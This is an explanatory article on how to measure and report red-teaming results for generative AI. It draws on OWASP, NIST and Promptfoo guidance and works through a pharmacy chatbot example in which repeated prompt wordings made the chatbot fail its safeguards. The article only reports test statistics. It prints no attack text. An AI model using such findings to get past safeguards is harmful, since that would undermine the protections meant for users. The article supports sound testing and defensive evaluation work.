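Guidance on red-teaming and guidance on statistics mostly come from different sources. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, divides a test into eight phases from planning to remediation and emphasizes reproducible findings. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the July draft included attack success rates, false positive rates and pass@k among its measures, and turned confirmed attacks into tests to repeat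 on later versions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on choosing, running and reporting them. A second publication on statistics followed in February. According to NIST's *New Report*, it distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second figure is less certain because a different set of questions would have given a different result.

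The same distinction applies to the pharmacy chatbot's 11 failures in 40 wordings. The interval from 16% to 43% estimates the failure rate across all wordings of that kind. A tester who cared only about those 40 could get a narrower interval by repeating each one.

For this kind of data, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeats. On two reasoning tasks, a set of language models averaged about 83%, but their answers to the same question were more consistent on one task than on the other. A red team could use the method to check whether two types of attack with the same average failure rate differ in how consistently the same prompt causes a failure. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions, which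 NIST asks evaluators to disclose.

Much of the advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, applies to red-teaming, although the guide explicitly excludes it. The guide recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, keeping the scoring criteria the same in every comparison, and using power analysis to decide whether a test is large enough. It also recommends that evaluators who revise a prompt or rubric during a test record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. In red-teaming, this record would also show how many wordings the red-teamer tried before one worked.

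### What a report should state

Promptfoo, which makes testing software, tracks more than 400 papers on jailbreaks. The company's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* reports that its staff often can't reproduce a published success rate without reconstructing details that most papers leave out. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about counting rules. The table lists what a reader needs to check a finding, with entries for the pharmacy chatbot.

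| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt and full conversation | In a restricted file, with the hidden instructions |
| System tested | Model version, interface, temperature, length limit and dates |
| How the tester found it | 41st prompt tried; discovering response excluded from all counts |
| Stopping rule | Sequential test of 5% against 30%, stopped after 9; all later sample sizes fixed in advance |
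| Repeats of the original | 14 failures in 50 (17% to 42%) |
| New wordings | 11 failures in 40, one run each (16% to 43%) |
| Harmless controls | 0 failures in 10 |
| Counting rule | Share of single attempts that failed |
| Scoring | Written definition; two reviewers read all 100 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts |
| Missing data | No empty or cut-off responses and no automatic retries |
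| Severity | Serious, rated by a pharmacist who had not seen the failure rate |
| Classification and action | Frequent, broad and serious; topic restricted until fixed |
| Retest | After the second fix, 1 failure in 50 repeats and 1 in 40 fresh wordings |
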